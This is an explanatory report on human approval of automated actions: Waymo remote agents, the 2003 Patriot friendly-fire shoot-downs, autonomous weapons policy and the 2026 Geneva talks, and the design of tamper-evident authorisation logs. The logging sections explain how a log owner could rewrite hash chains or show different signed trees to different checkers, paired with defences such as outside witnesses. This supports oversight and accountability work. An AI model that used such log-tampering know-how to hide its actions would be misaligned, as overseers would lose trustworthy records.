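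The most promising remedy is to ask people for fewer approvals that each cover more. Waymo can now mark a region as being without power, which gives every car there the context it lacked and reduces the number of requests. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. One person with a map of the power cut can probably judge it better than 70 agents who each see one junction. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to a Waymo blog post quoted by Stanford CIS, so this change could avoid many requests. However, one mistake now affects every car in the region. Such an approval therefore needs limits of place and time, like the one for the warehouse robot's aisles, and a more careful approver.

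Anthropic reported in *Beyond Permission Prompts* (2025) that its coding program made 84% fewer permission requests in the company's own use when it was confined to set folders and network addresses, within which it could act without asking. In a physical system, a guard that keeps hands off the belt while the motor has power similarly removes most of the reason to ask.

### Oversight as an excuse

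Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Green concludes that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable and shift blame from those who chose the systems to the people overseeing them. He proposes that, before using an algorithm, institutions provide evidence that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

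The reporting on Austin shows how quickly blame can shift to the agent. Two days after the NTSB's preliminary account, a trade magazine ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although the board had not determined a cause. The agent did give a wrong answer, but someone else wrote the question, decided that one answer was enough to release the car, and chose what the agent would see.

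The companies insist that the car's software does the driving and that agents only advise. If so, the software is responsible for following bad advice. But if the car in practice moves because an agent says "No", the agent is an approver, and the company owes that person the time, evidence and training an approver needs. A company shouldn't be able to tell regulators that agents only advise, then say the agent approved the move when something goes wrong.

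Defenders of human approval reply that a person can notice things that no rule covers. Removing the person doesn't fix a bad system either. Waymo's earlier software fault, for example, sent cars past school buses without anybody's approval. Refusals also provide evidence of where a system fails, and a site loses that evidence if nobody can refuse.

These replies are convincing for approvals that people can actually carry out, but not for every approval a company might add. The sensible burden of proof, close to Green's, is that whoever relies on an approver to make a system safe should show how many bad proposals approvers stop under realistic load. If that number is unknown, the approval shouldn't count in the safety case, and the system has to be acceptable without it.

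The approver of a single action also needs the support of someone who can halt the whole operation. Shepardson reports that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law, and that Waymo refused. No answer from an agent in Michigan could have stopped that driving. Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide between stopping and carrying on in such a case, and whether outsiders should take part in the decision. At a plant, the equivalent would be a named person who has the authority to withdraw the planner's right to propose restarts and has no production target to meet.

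## Human authorisation of the use of force

Military commanders can already halt a whole operation by forbidding a weapon in an area or withdrawing it from use. Governments disagree about whether a person must also approve each target or each shot. The question is harder to settle for weapons than for a conveyor. Weapons are meant to cause harm, so a designer can't remove the danger with a guard. Holding fire isn't always the safe default either, because an incoming missile may kill the people who do so.

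### From detection to firing

Soldiers call the sequence that leads to an attack the kill chain. For an air-defence battery or an armed drone, it runs roughly as follows.

1. A sensor detects an object.
2. Software follows the object and builds a track.
3. The software classifies the track, for example as an aircraft, a missile or a truck.
4. A person or a program identifies the object as hostile, friendly or civilian.
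5. A person or a program selects it as a target. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.
6. The weapon fires.
7. The munition steers itself or an operator steers it, and sometimes the operator can still divert it.

A person may approve the area and time, the class of target, the single target, or the shot.

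| What a person approves | What the weapon still chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Area and time | Which objects to attack, and when | A drone that may search a valley until noon |
| Class of target | Which objects belong to the class | A drone that attacks any active radar it finds |
| Single target | The path and the moment of impact | A drone that an operator locks onto one tank |
| The shot | At most the steering | A missile that leaves when an officer presses a button |

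Approval of an area and approval of a class of targets usually go together. The Israeli Harpy drone has worked this way since the early 1990s. People choose where to send it, and it finds and destroys radar transmitters by itself.

An early approval leaves a long execution gap. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. At 30 km/h, each could be up to 10 km away, so the swarm might have to search about 314 square kilometres. It is uncertain whether the commander's approval to attack the formation covers a single tank found in that area. Like the approval for the warehouse robot's aisles, the order should state what cancels it, such as the formation breaking up.

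Approving each shot brings human authorisation closer to the use of force, but the approver still depends on the software that combined the sensor data and proposed the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this software should count as a weapon system in its own right, since it can select targets before any drone or missile is involved.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot is a US air-defence system whose computer classifies radar tracks and can either recommend that its crew fire or fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people.

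On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the inquiry, the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because of how its track moved. The classification criteria were broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not only those Iraq might have had.

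The battery's crew saw a track that appeared to be a missile flying towards them. The system sent a coded challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no answer. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second identification mode. The crew also lacked the wider picture of the airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

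The operators had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats, not on the threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. The inquiry judged that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. US Central Command's investigation found that the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready but didn't order a shot. The system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. On this account, an order that the crew understood as preparation also allowed the system to fire.

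In 2005, a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the automatic identification of friendly aircraft had worked poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and that the batteries shared too little information with the rest of the air defences. It also found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software, an approach that suited a heavy missile attack but not the war that took place.

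Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, a ratio of roughly 4,600 friendly flights to each missile. If the system had recognised every missile and misclassified only one friendly flight in 4,600, half of its missile alarms would have been for friendly aircraft. A crew that had seen the software perform well in tests against missiles would have had little reason to expect so many false alarms.

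The task force recommended more operator involvement and control. The Tornado case suggests this isn't enough by itself, because a crew was involved and fired anyway. Both the classification and the apparent approach came from the same radar track, and the missing reply was consistent with either a broken transponder or a missile. People under time pressure also tend to accept a machine's classification, as experiments on automation bias show. A radio call to a headquarters that knew where the Tornado was would have helped more than a second person looking at the same screen.

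### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense sets out its main rules in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous one that a person can monitor and stop.

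US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapons use force. It doesn't require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. A commander may be able to apply that judgment when choosing where and when to activate a weapon. The directive doesn't specify which levels are appropriate. The US government told the United Nations in 2016 that it had kept the phrase flexible because the right level depends on the situation.

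Other requirements are more concrete. Tests must show that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts, and that it finishes its attack within the period and area that the commander intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the attack or ask the operator for further input. The display must show what the operator has to do and what the system will do. On Scharre's account, that distinction was decisive in the F/A-18 case.

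Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it before units receive it. A substantial change to the software, mission, surroundings or targets requires a new review.

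Four groups are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by engaging objects, not people
- operator-supervised weapons that protect remotely operated or autonomous vehicles in the same way
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jamming

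The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive doesn't apply to mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles.

A Patriot battery that defends a base would probably be exempt from the senior review. The exemption makes sense for crews who have only seconds to act, but it also covers the type of weapon involved in the best-documented fatal errors. Exempt weapons still have to pass the tests.

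Outsiders can't judge how strictly the Pentagon applies its rules. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about which weapons went through the review. According to Just Security, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. For these weapons, the operator's approval is an authorisation point that the system itself may not enforce, and a new order could remove it overnight.

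### The update of 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could put US and allied personnel at risk. He asked what protections would remain if the new version shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement. The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote. Congress could make its requirements harder to remove by writing them into the annual defence bill.

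The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. An Outlook India overview from the weeks before the Geneva conference in November still describes the existing requirement of human judgement and mentions no new version. A revision could exist without being public. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

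That doctrine says that people currently initiate actions, with a human in the loop. It predicts a shift to systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and says that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own. The official was describing the present, so this can be consistent with the doctrine's new chapter, which concerns the future.

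### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 introduced into the debate in 2013. The phrase had no precise meaning at first. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed one, with two conditions, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. A weapon that recognises the shape of a tank but cannot detect that the tank's crew is surrendering fails this condition wherever crews may surrender. A similar weapon used against unmanned radars in a desert might meet it.

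The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The condition is not met if the engineer doesn't know where the army will use the weapon, the commander doesn't know how it classifies targets, and the operator sees only a symbol.

A person's approval of each shot is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet the tracking and tracing conditions. The Patriot battery's crew approved the shot at the Tornado, but tracking failed because the software responded to a flight path that a missile and a landing aircraft can share, not to whether anything threatened the battery. Tracing is harder to judge. The crew understood that they were firing a missile, but their training hadn't prepared them for the software's false alarms, and the people who had set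 the software's broad criteria weren't there.

The US government objects to the word "control". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it argued that human judgement over the use of force doesn't require manual control of the weapon, and that machines should help carry out the commander's intentions. A missile that corrects its own course gives the operator less manual control but hits the intended target more often. This is a good argument against defining control as constant steering but a weak one against the tracking condition, under which the more accurate missile would be an improvement.

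US policy requires the people who authorise and operate a weapon to act with appropriate care and within the law, and lets the department decide how much judgement is appropriate. Under the two philosophical conditions, someone would also have to show that a particular weapon, in a particular setting, responds to the right reasons and that a competent person answers for it. Neither approach has an agreed test, and governments also use "meaningful human control" loosely. Investigators can still use the two conditions to decide what to look for after a wrong attack.

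### When jamming cuts the link

A person can approve an individual target only if the weapon can send a picture and receive an answer. In Ukraine, both sides jam radio links, which gives them a strong reason to build drones that can attack without waiting for approval.

In the most common solution, an operator selects a target while the link works, and the drone's image recognition then follows that target to impact without further human control. Ukraine's defence ministry describes a similar division for its newer interceptor drones, in which the operator picks an incoming drone and orders the attack, and the interceptor carries it out on its own.

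A person can call off a drone's attack only while the link to the drone works. A drone flying at 30 metres per second that loses its link 2 km from the target flies for another 67 seconds, and a bus may stop beside the target in that time. A designer could make the drone abort whenever the link fails, but an enemy could then defeat every such drone with a jammer. Directive 3000.09 doesn't settle whether a drone should abort when it loses its link, because it requires a drone to abort or ask for input only if it can't complete the attack as the commander intended.

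Some drones can find a target after losing their link to the operator. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence described the Russian V2U drone, in use since February 2025, as able to select and attack targets without an operator. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council raised the same possibility about a Turkish drone in Libya, though the manufacturer disputes it. Ukraine has also experimented with such drones. *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a statement by Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

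### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The details below come from other outlets' accounts of a New York Times investigation published in August. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, operators had directed the drone to the gas station, and its software chose the final target, probably propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded beside it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

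Nobody observed the drone's software making that choice. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators inferred it from several findings.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Drones of this type had cameras but no antennas for an operator | Nobody steered them by radio | Steering through an optical fibre, which would normally leave a spool |
| The group of about six drones sent no radio signals | No live video went back by radio | The same |
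| A small Nvidia computer held images of the terrain | The drone could find its way without an operator | Whether it also chose its target |
| The code listed kinds of objects to attack | The software could select such objects | Whether it did so on this flight |
| The drone hit a wall | It missed | What it was aiming at |

Together, the findings make it likely that no operator controlled the drone at the end. They are weaker evidence that the drone selected the tanks, because a drone can carry recognition software and still fly to a fixed point on a map. In a provenance graph, this is the difference between using an input and deriving a result from it.

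Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the published article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Officials showed reporters two other drones that had stayed largely intact. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, but this doesn't establish how they behaved. All the other evidence comes from one side in the war, and Russia hasn't confirmed autonomous targeting. Several news outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on the same investigation, so they count as one source.

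Even if the inference is right, people made the most important choice, to send an explosive drone to a gas station in a city. They approved the area and, by training the software on certain objects, the class of target, but not the individual target or the moment of attack. Whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon under the US definition depends on the meaning of "specific target group". A lawyer could argue that the tanks at one named station are such a group, which would make the drone semi-autonomous.

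Human approval protects civilians only if the person approving wants to spare them. An operator with a working video link might have seen the building or the people sheltering below it and turned the drone away, or might have flown it more accurately into the tanks, with worse results.

### The review conference in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding.

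The convention's seventh review conference ended early on Saturday, 21 November 2026. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, according to Anews. The instrument could be a binding protocol or something weaker. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations refused the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The decision creates no new restrictions in the meantime.

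Most participants wanted more than the conference agreed. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, though the UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

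The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, when, or where. Without this knowledge, a person can't properly judge whether an attack will harm civilians excessively. The ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Its 2021 recommendations included limits on the types of target, on the duration and area of use, and on use near civilians, as well as human supervision with time to intervene. These measures correspond closely to the first two rows of the table of approvals, plus a person on the loop.

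States that favour a treaty add that national rules can change quickly, as the pending US update shows. The UN human rights office is concerned about accountability. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the office is also concerned about armed groups and criminal organisations acquiring weapons that target people.

Opponents reply that the law of war already covers these weapons, since an attack that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians is illegal whether a person or a program aims it. They therefore prefer national safeguards and non-binding guidance. The United States has also argued in Geneva that better sensors and guidance can reduce civilian deaths, and that a broad ban could prevent this. Countries that expect their rivals to use faster weapons are also reluctant to give them up. India opposes a blanket prohibition but wants rules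 on the use and effects of these weapons.

The argument from existing law is convincing for a ship's defence against missiles over open water, where nearly everything that flies fast towards the ship is a threat. It is much weaker for a drone that searches a town for an hour, because the commander has to judge the likely civilian harm before launch, when nobody knows who will be near the target. A limit on area and duration would make that judgement possible and is more precise than "appropriate" judgement or "meaningful" control.

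Opponents of a treaty have a better argument about compliance. A treaty wouldn't bind states that stay outside it, and inspectors would struggle to verify a rule that a person must approve each target, because a software change can add or remove that step on the same drone. Restrictions on target types are also hard to verify. Investigators in Ukraine could read the list of objects the drones would attack only because nobody had encrypted the computers.

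## Recording evidence and decisions so that the record can be trusted

A software update can remove an approval step without any outward sign, so anyone who later has to judge an action depends on what the system recorded at the time. The people who read the record may not trust each other. After an injury at the assembly station, for example, the engineers will look for a fault, and the injured person's lawyer may suspect that the engineers caused it. The record therefore has to contain enough to reconstruct the decision, and outsiders need a way to check that nobody has changed it.

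### The authorisation record

An authorisation record is the stored account of one proposed action. In Or's proposal, the record has nine fields: the observations available, the proposed action, the state estimate, evidence of whether that estimate is reliable, the constraints in force, the decision, any fallback or modification, the times, and an audit trace with versions and reason codes. Keeping the estimate separate from the evidence about its reliability lets a reviewer distinguish an unsafe action from a reasonable action based on bad data.

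Or's schema, designed to compare automatic gates, has no field for the person who approved the action or for what happened afterwards. Those gaps matter less for automatic gates, but at the station an investigator will probably ask about both first. The table adds fields for both, for what the approver saw, and for an identifier. Its values are invented and follow the restart in the earlier timeline.

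| Field | Entry for this restart |
|---|---|
| Identifier | R-20931 |
| Observations | Frame 48112 from camera 2; line mode, version 41 |
| Proposed action | RESUME, conveyor 1, from the planner on behalf of operator 17 |
| State estimate | RUN mode, gripper open |
| Reliability of the estimate | Label score 0.97 (limit 0.95); clock error at most 0.1 s |
| Constraints | RUN mode, gripper open, decision no more than 29.9 s old |
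| Decision | Allow: conditions true, version still 41 |
| Fallback | None used |
| Times | Decision 08:14:00.000, validation 08:14:01.000, last check 08:14:21.005, release 08:14:21.007 |
| Versions | Fingerprints of the planner, the classifier and the PLC program; policy version 12 |
| Approver | Operator 17, at the line panel, 08:14:21.000 |
| What the approver saw | Fingerprint of the stored screen image; on screen for 19 s |
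| Reported effect | PLC executed RESUME at 08:14:21.015; drive measured motor current at 08:14:21.3 |

The identifier matters because the same command recurs. In Fatmi's sample record, the request's fingerprint covers only the action, so every RESUME for conveyor 1 would have the same fingerprint.

A version number is useful only if the site keeps the version it refers to. Once an engineer has overwritten policy version 12, someone reading the record can't tell from the number what the policy contained. If the planner runs on a supplier's servers, the site can't compute a fingerprint of the model and can only record the name and version that the supplier reports, so it should also keep the complete prompt, settings and response.

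Designers are more likely to leave out the screen image than any other field. Without it, nobody can tell whether the operator was shown a picture of the belt or only the planner's summary. The Machinery Regulation, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, requires the information needed to control a machine to be unambiguous and not so extensive that it overloads the operator. A stored screen image is good evidence of whether a site met that requirement.

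### Authorised, released and carried out

A log entry that reads "restart approved" does not show whether the belt moved. D'Agati and colleagues therefore treat authorisation, commit, release and effect as separate states. A command that fails its last check is marked "withheld". Only a report from the actuator or controller can confirm an effect, and a released command without such a report stays marked "unknown effect".

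Suppose the gate authorises 985 restarts in a month and withholds 12 of them at the last check, which leaves 973 released. The PLC confirms 970 starts, reports one failure and sends no report on the other two. A log that recorded only authorisations would show 985 starts, although at most 972 took place.

The planner can't fill this gap with its own account. *ADF-EA* (2026), a design for software agents that operate devices, makes the general point that an agent's claim that an earlier action succeeded cannot establish a missing effect. The PLC's report is better evidence, and a reading from a current sensor on the motor cable is better still, because the PLC can execute the command without the motor running.

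The component that has the information should write each entry and sign it with its own key. The table above then combines several entries that share an identifier. This also suits an append-only log, since the effect is a new entry instead of a change to an old one.

The twelve withheld restarts are near misses. In each case, the conditions held at validation but not at the last check, so the gate stopped a command that would otherwise have reached a changed line. Staff at a site with no accidents in a year know little about its risk, but with 12 near misses a month they can see whether these cluster around shift changes or one type of jam. The log must also include refusals, because three of Or's measures of the gate cannot be calculated from permitted actions alone: the share of invalid proposals it interrupts, the share of valid proposals it interrupts needlessly, and the share of invalid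 proposals it interrupts before the point of no return.

If the gate records every refusal, a faulty planner might submit a thousand bad proposals a minute and make the other entries hard to find. The gate can store the first few refusals in full and then add one entry with a count of the rest.

Stops need their own entries. In the conveyor experiments, the gate releases a supervisory stop without a commit, so a history built from the commit log would show the belt starting but never show a planner or the production software stopping it. A restart can wait until the log has stored the decision, and the gate should refuse it if the log is unavailable, but a stop should go out before it is logged. Waiting for the log adds little delay to a restart. Fatmi measured a median of 0.71 milliseconds and a 95th percentile of 3.18 milliseconds for writing a decision, on one developer's computer. An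 atomic commit keeps this writing time from widening the execution gap.

### Making changes detectable

A tamper-evident log lets others detect a change to an entry, but doesn't prevent it. It relies on a cryptographic hash, a function that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, here 32 bytes. Changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

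The simplest form is a hash chain. Each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

If somebody changes entry 500, h₅₀₀ and all later hashes no longer match. Fatmi's sample record works this way, with a field that holds the previous hash.

A hash chain alone doesn't stop someone who controls the computer from changing an entry and recomputing every later hash, which takes seconds for a million entries. In Fatmi's tests, the gate kept the log on its own machine. Detecting such a change requires someone outside to hold a copy of a recent hash. Checking an entry against that copy means recomputing the chain from that entry onwards.

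A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. For eight entries it works as follows.

1. The log hashes each entry, which gives eight hashes, L₁ to L₈.
2. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the four results in pairs, and then the last two. The final hash is the root, which depends on all eight entries.
3. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the log supplies the entry and three hashes: L₄, the hash of the pair L₁ and L₂, and the hash that covers entries 5 to 8.
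4. The checker hashes entry 3, combines it with L₄, combines the result with the second hash and then with the third. If the outcome equals the root, entry 3 is in the log and unchanged.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof has 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. At 1 kB per entry, the whole log would be about a gigabyte.

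The checker still needs to know that the root is the right one, so the log regularly publishes a signed tree head, a digitally signed record of the number of entries, the time and the root. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies this construction for public logs of website certificates. The log can also prove that an older tree is the beginning of a newer one, which shows that nobody has rewritten or removed the earlier entries. This proof is about as short as the first.

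A signature doesn't protect against a dishonest log owner, who could sign one tree for the inspector and another for the insurer, each of which would pass every check. The remedy is an outside witness, which stores the last tree head it saw and countersigns a new one only after checking that the new tree extends the old. The witness should belong to a separate trust domain, such as an insurer or a safety authority. It sees only hashes, so it learns almost nothing about production.

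The protection starts when the witness countersigns. If the log publishes a tree head every minute and receives 50 entries a second, the newest 3,000 entries are unprotected at the end of each minute, and someone who acts quickly after an accident could still alter them. A site can shorten the interval or have the gate trigger a tree head after every emergency stop.

Hashes can't show that the log is complete. A start from the drive's keypad still leaves no entry, and the log remains consistent. If the PLC numbers its reports, a jump from 4,415 to 4,417 shows that one is missing, but a device that never reports leaves no gap. Hashes also can't show whether a reading was correct when it was logged. The site has to keep copies of the log, since the witness can prove that a destroyed log existed but can't restore it.

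Some designs use the log while the system is running, so a forged entry can cause harm directly. Zagarella describes a rule that tightens approval requirements immediately after a failed check and relaxes them slowly after repeated successes. Anyone who could insert false successes could therefore loosen the requirements. Under this rule, the software has to verify the chain before relying on it and treat every check in a broken chain as failed.

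### Storing enough without storing everything

Authorisation records take up far less storage than raw sensor data. A station that writes 50 entries a second at 1 kB each produces 4.3 GB a day, or 1.6 TB a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Cameras and laser scanners that together produce 100 MB a second generate 8.6 TB a day, or more than 3,000 TB a year.

The usual compromise is to keep hashes of all the data but raw data only from around each decision. One 32-byte hash for each second of sensor data adds 2.8 MB a day. If the station keeps the raw data from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after each of its 1,000 restarts a month, it stores 6 TB a month instead of about 260 TB. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for AI agents, applies the same idea to its audit entries, which record the caller, hashes of the input and output, the policy version and the outcome.

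A fingerprint proves that a stored recording is the original, but it can't restore a deleted recording or show what was in it. How the software chooses which data to keep therefore matters. If it stores pictures only when the gate makes a decision, there will be none of a belt that somebody started at the keypad, or of an injury that happened while the belt was running normally. The software may also keep nothing from the worst failures, because it detected nothing worth keeping.

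A site can reduce this risk by adding triggers that don't depend on the planner or the gate, such as the emergency stop, the motor current and a button that anyone can press. It should also keep some randomly chosen minutes to show how the line looks when no trigger fires. A buffer of the last ten minutes takes 60 GB and gives people time to press the button. The length of recording covered by each hash also matters, because a checker needs all of it to verify any part. With one hash per hour, proving that a ten-second clip is genuine would require 360 GB of data.

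### Recorders for robots

Researchers have proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) supports the idea of an "ethical black box" that would also store the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning. The paper leaves open which data the box should hold, how often and for how long it should record, and how to protect privacy. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds.

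*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the proposal into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't disturb the robot. The format has separate fields for the position the software demanded from each motor and the position the motor reached. It also has fields for sensor values, camera pictures, spoken or typed commands, and the robot's decision with a reason.

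Nearly all of these fields are optional. Apart from the heading, a record of the robot's operation needs only the robot's time and a checksum, so a recorder could comply without storing any decisions. The draft has a field for the person responsible for the robot but none for someone who approved a particular action.

The draft's protection is also weaker than the word "securely" in its definition suggests. The checksum is deliberately non-cryptographic, so it reveals accidental damage but not tampering. Anyone who changes a record can compute a new checksum. With room for 10,000 records and one written every two seconds, the memory fills in about five and a half hours. Each new record then overwrites the oldest, so a robot that keeps working after an accident will erase the evidence. The two-second interval, the suggested default for movements and short-range sensors, is reasonable for a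 slow robot. At the conveyor, 200 PLC scans would fall between two records, and the log would not show that a pause arrived 10 milliseconds too late.

All of this is a first draft published for comment. Its strongest feature may be the shared format, which would let an investigator who can read one manufacturer's recorder read them all.

### Clocks and the order of events

After an accident at the station, the central question may be whether someone pressed pause before or after the gate released the restart. A clock error of 55 milliseconds, like the larger one in D'Agati and colleagues' experiments, can reverse the answer. Suppose the clock on the operator's panel is 55 milliseconds slow and the operator presses pause at 08:14:21.030, just after the belt has started. The panel records 08:14:20.975, which is before the gate's last check, so the gate appears to have ignored a pause. If the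 clock were fast by the same amount, the log could hide a real fault.

Every time stamp needs a bound on its error. If one clock may be off by up to 55 milliseconds and another by up to 4, their time stamps show which of two events happened first only when they differ by more than 59 milliseconds. The order of entries in the log can't resolve closer cases, because entries may arrive in a different order from the events they record.

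The order of events can often be established without clocks, because a message can't arrive before it is sent. Leslie Lamport developed this principle in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), and version numbers rely on it. If the PLC reports that it executed RESUME at version 41 and the pause created version 42, the belt started before the pause, whatever the clocks show. In their experiments without a shared clock, D'Agati and colleagues ordered events by version numbers alone.

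Hashes can also show the order of events. Zagarella's draft calls for a flag showing that the check came before the action, but that flag is only as reliable as the program that writes it. If the gate sends the hash of its decision entry along with the command, and the PLC copies that hash into its report of the effect, the decision entry must have existed before the report.

Published formats are often too coarse to answer these questions. Fatmi's sample record gives the time in whole seconds, although its chain preserves the order of decisions at one gate. Winfield and colleagues store the robot's clock time beside the recorder's, so an investigator can measure the difference. Their example shows why a sequence number is still needed. The thirteenth record is timed at 08:40:27, but the records before and after it are timed at 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. This is almost certainly a copying error,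 and the record's position reveals it.

### What the law requires

The legal duties are much narrower than the record described here.

| Rule | What the system has to record | How long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Events relevant to risks and to monitoring in use | At least six months |
| EU Machinery Regulation, control systems | Interventions, and versions of safety software loaded after sale | Five years after the upload |
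| EU Machinery Regulation, self-evolving machines | Safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | One year |
| UN Regulation No. 157, automated lane keeping | Switching on and off, takeover demands, overrides, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions, severe failures | Until newer entries overwrite them |
| US rule on event data recorders (49 CFR Part 563) | Speed, throttle and braking before a crash, and the force of the crash | Seconds before the crash |

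*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Like the Act's duties on human oversight, it doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act requires two people to confirm a match only for these systems, so it requires the approver to be named only where it requires an approval. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company guide still in draft, overstates the duty by presenting the list as a minimum for high-risk systems in general. The six-month minimum for keeping logs comes from Articles 19 and 26, and other laws can change it.

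Logs kept under the Machinery Regulation serve only to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request, so the Regulation gives an injured worker no right to see them. According to *Why the Regulation Matters*, an article by the automation equipment supplier Festo, manufacturers must also keep the source code of safety software for at least ten years. Machines placed on the market under the older directive before 20 January 2027 may stay on sale, according to a summary by the consultancy IBF Solutions, so the new logging duties won't cover every machine in a factory.

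Neither the station's planner nor its release check is a safety system, so probably no rule in the table requires the site to record who approved a restart or what that person saw.

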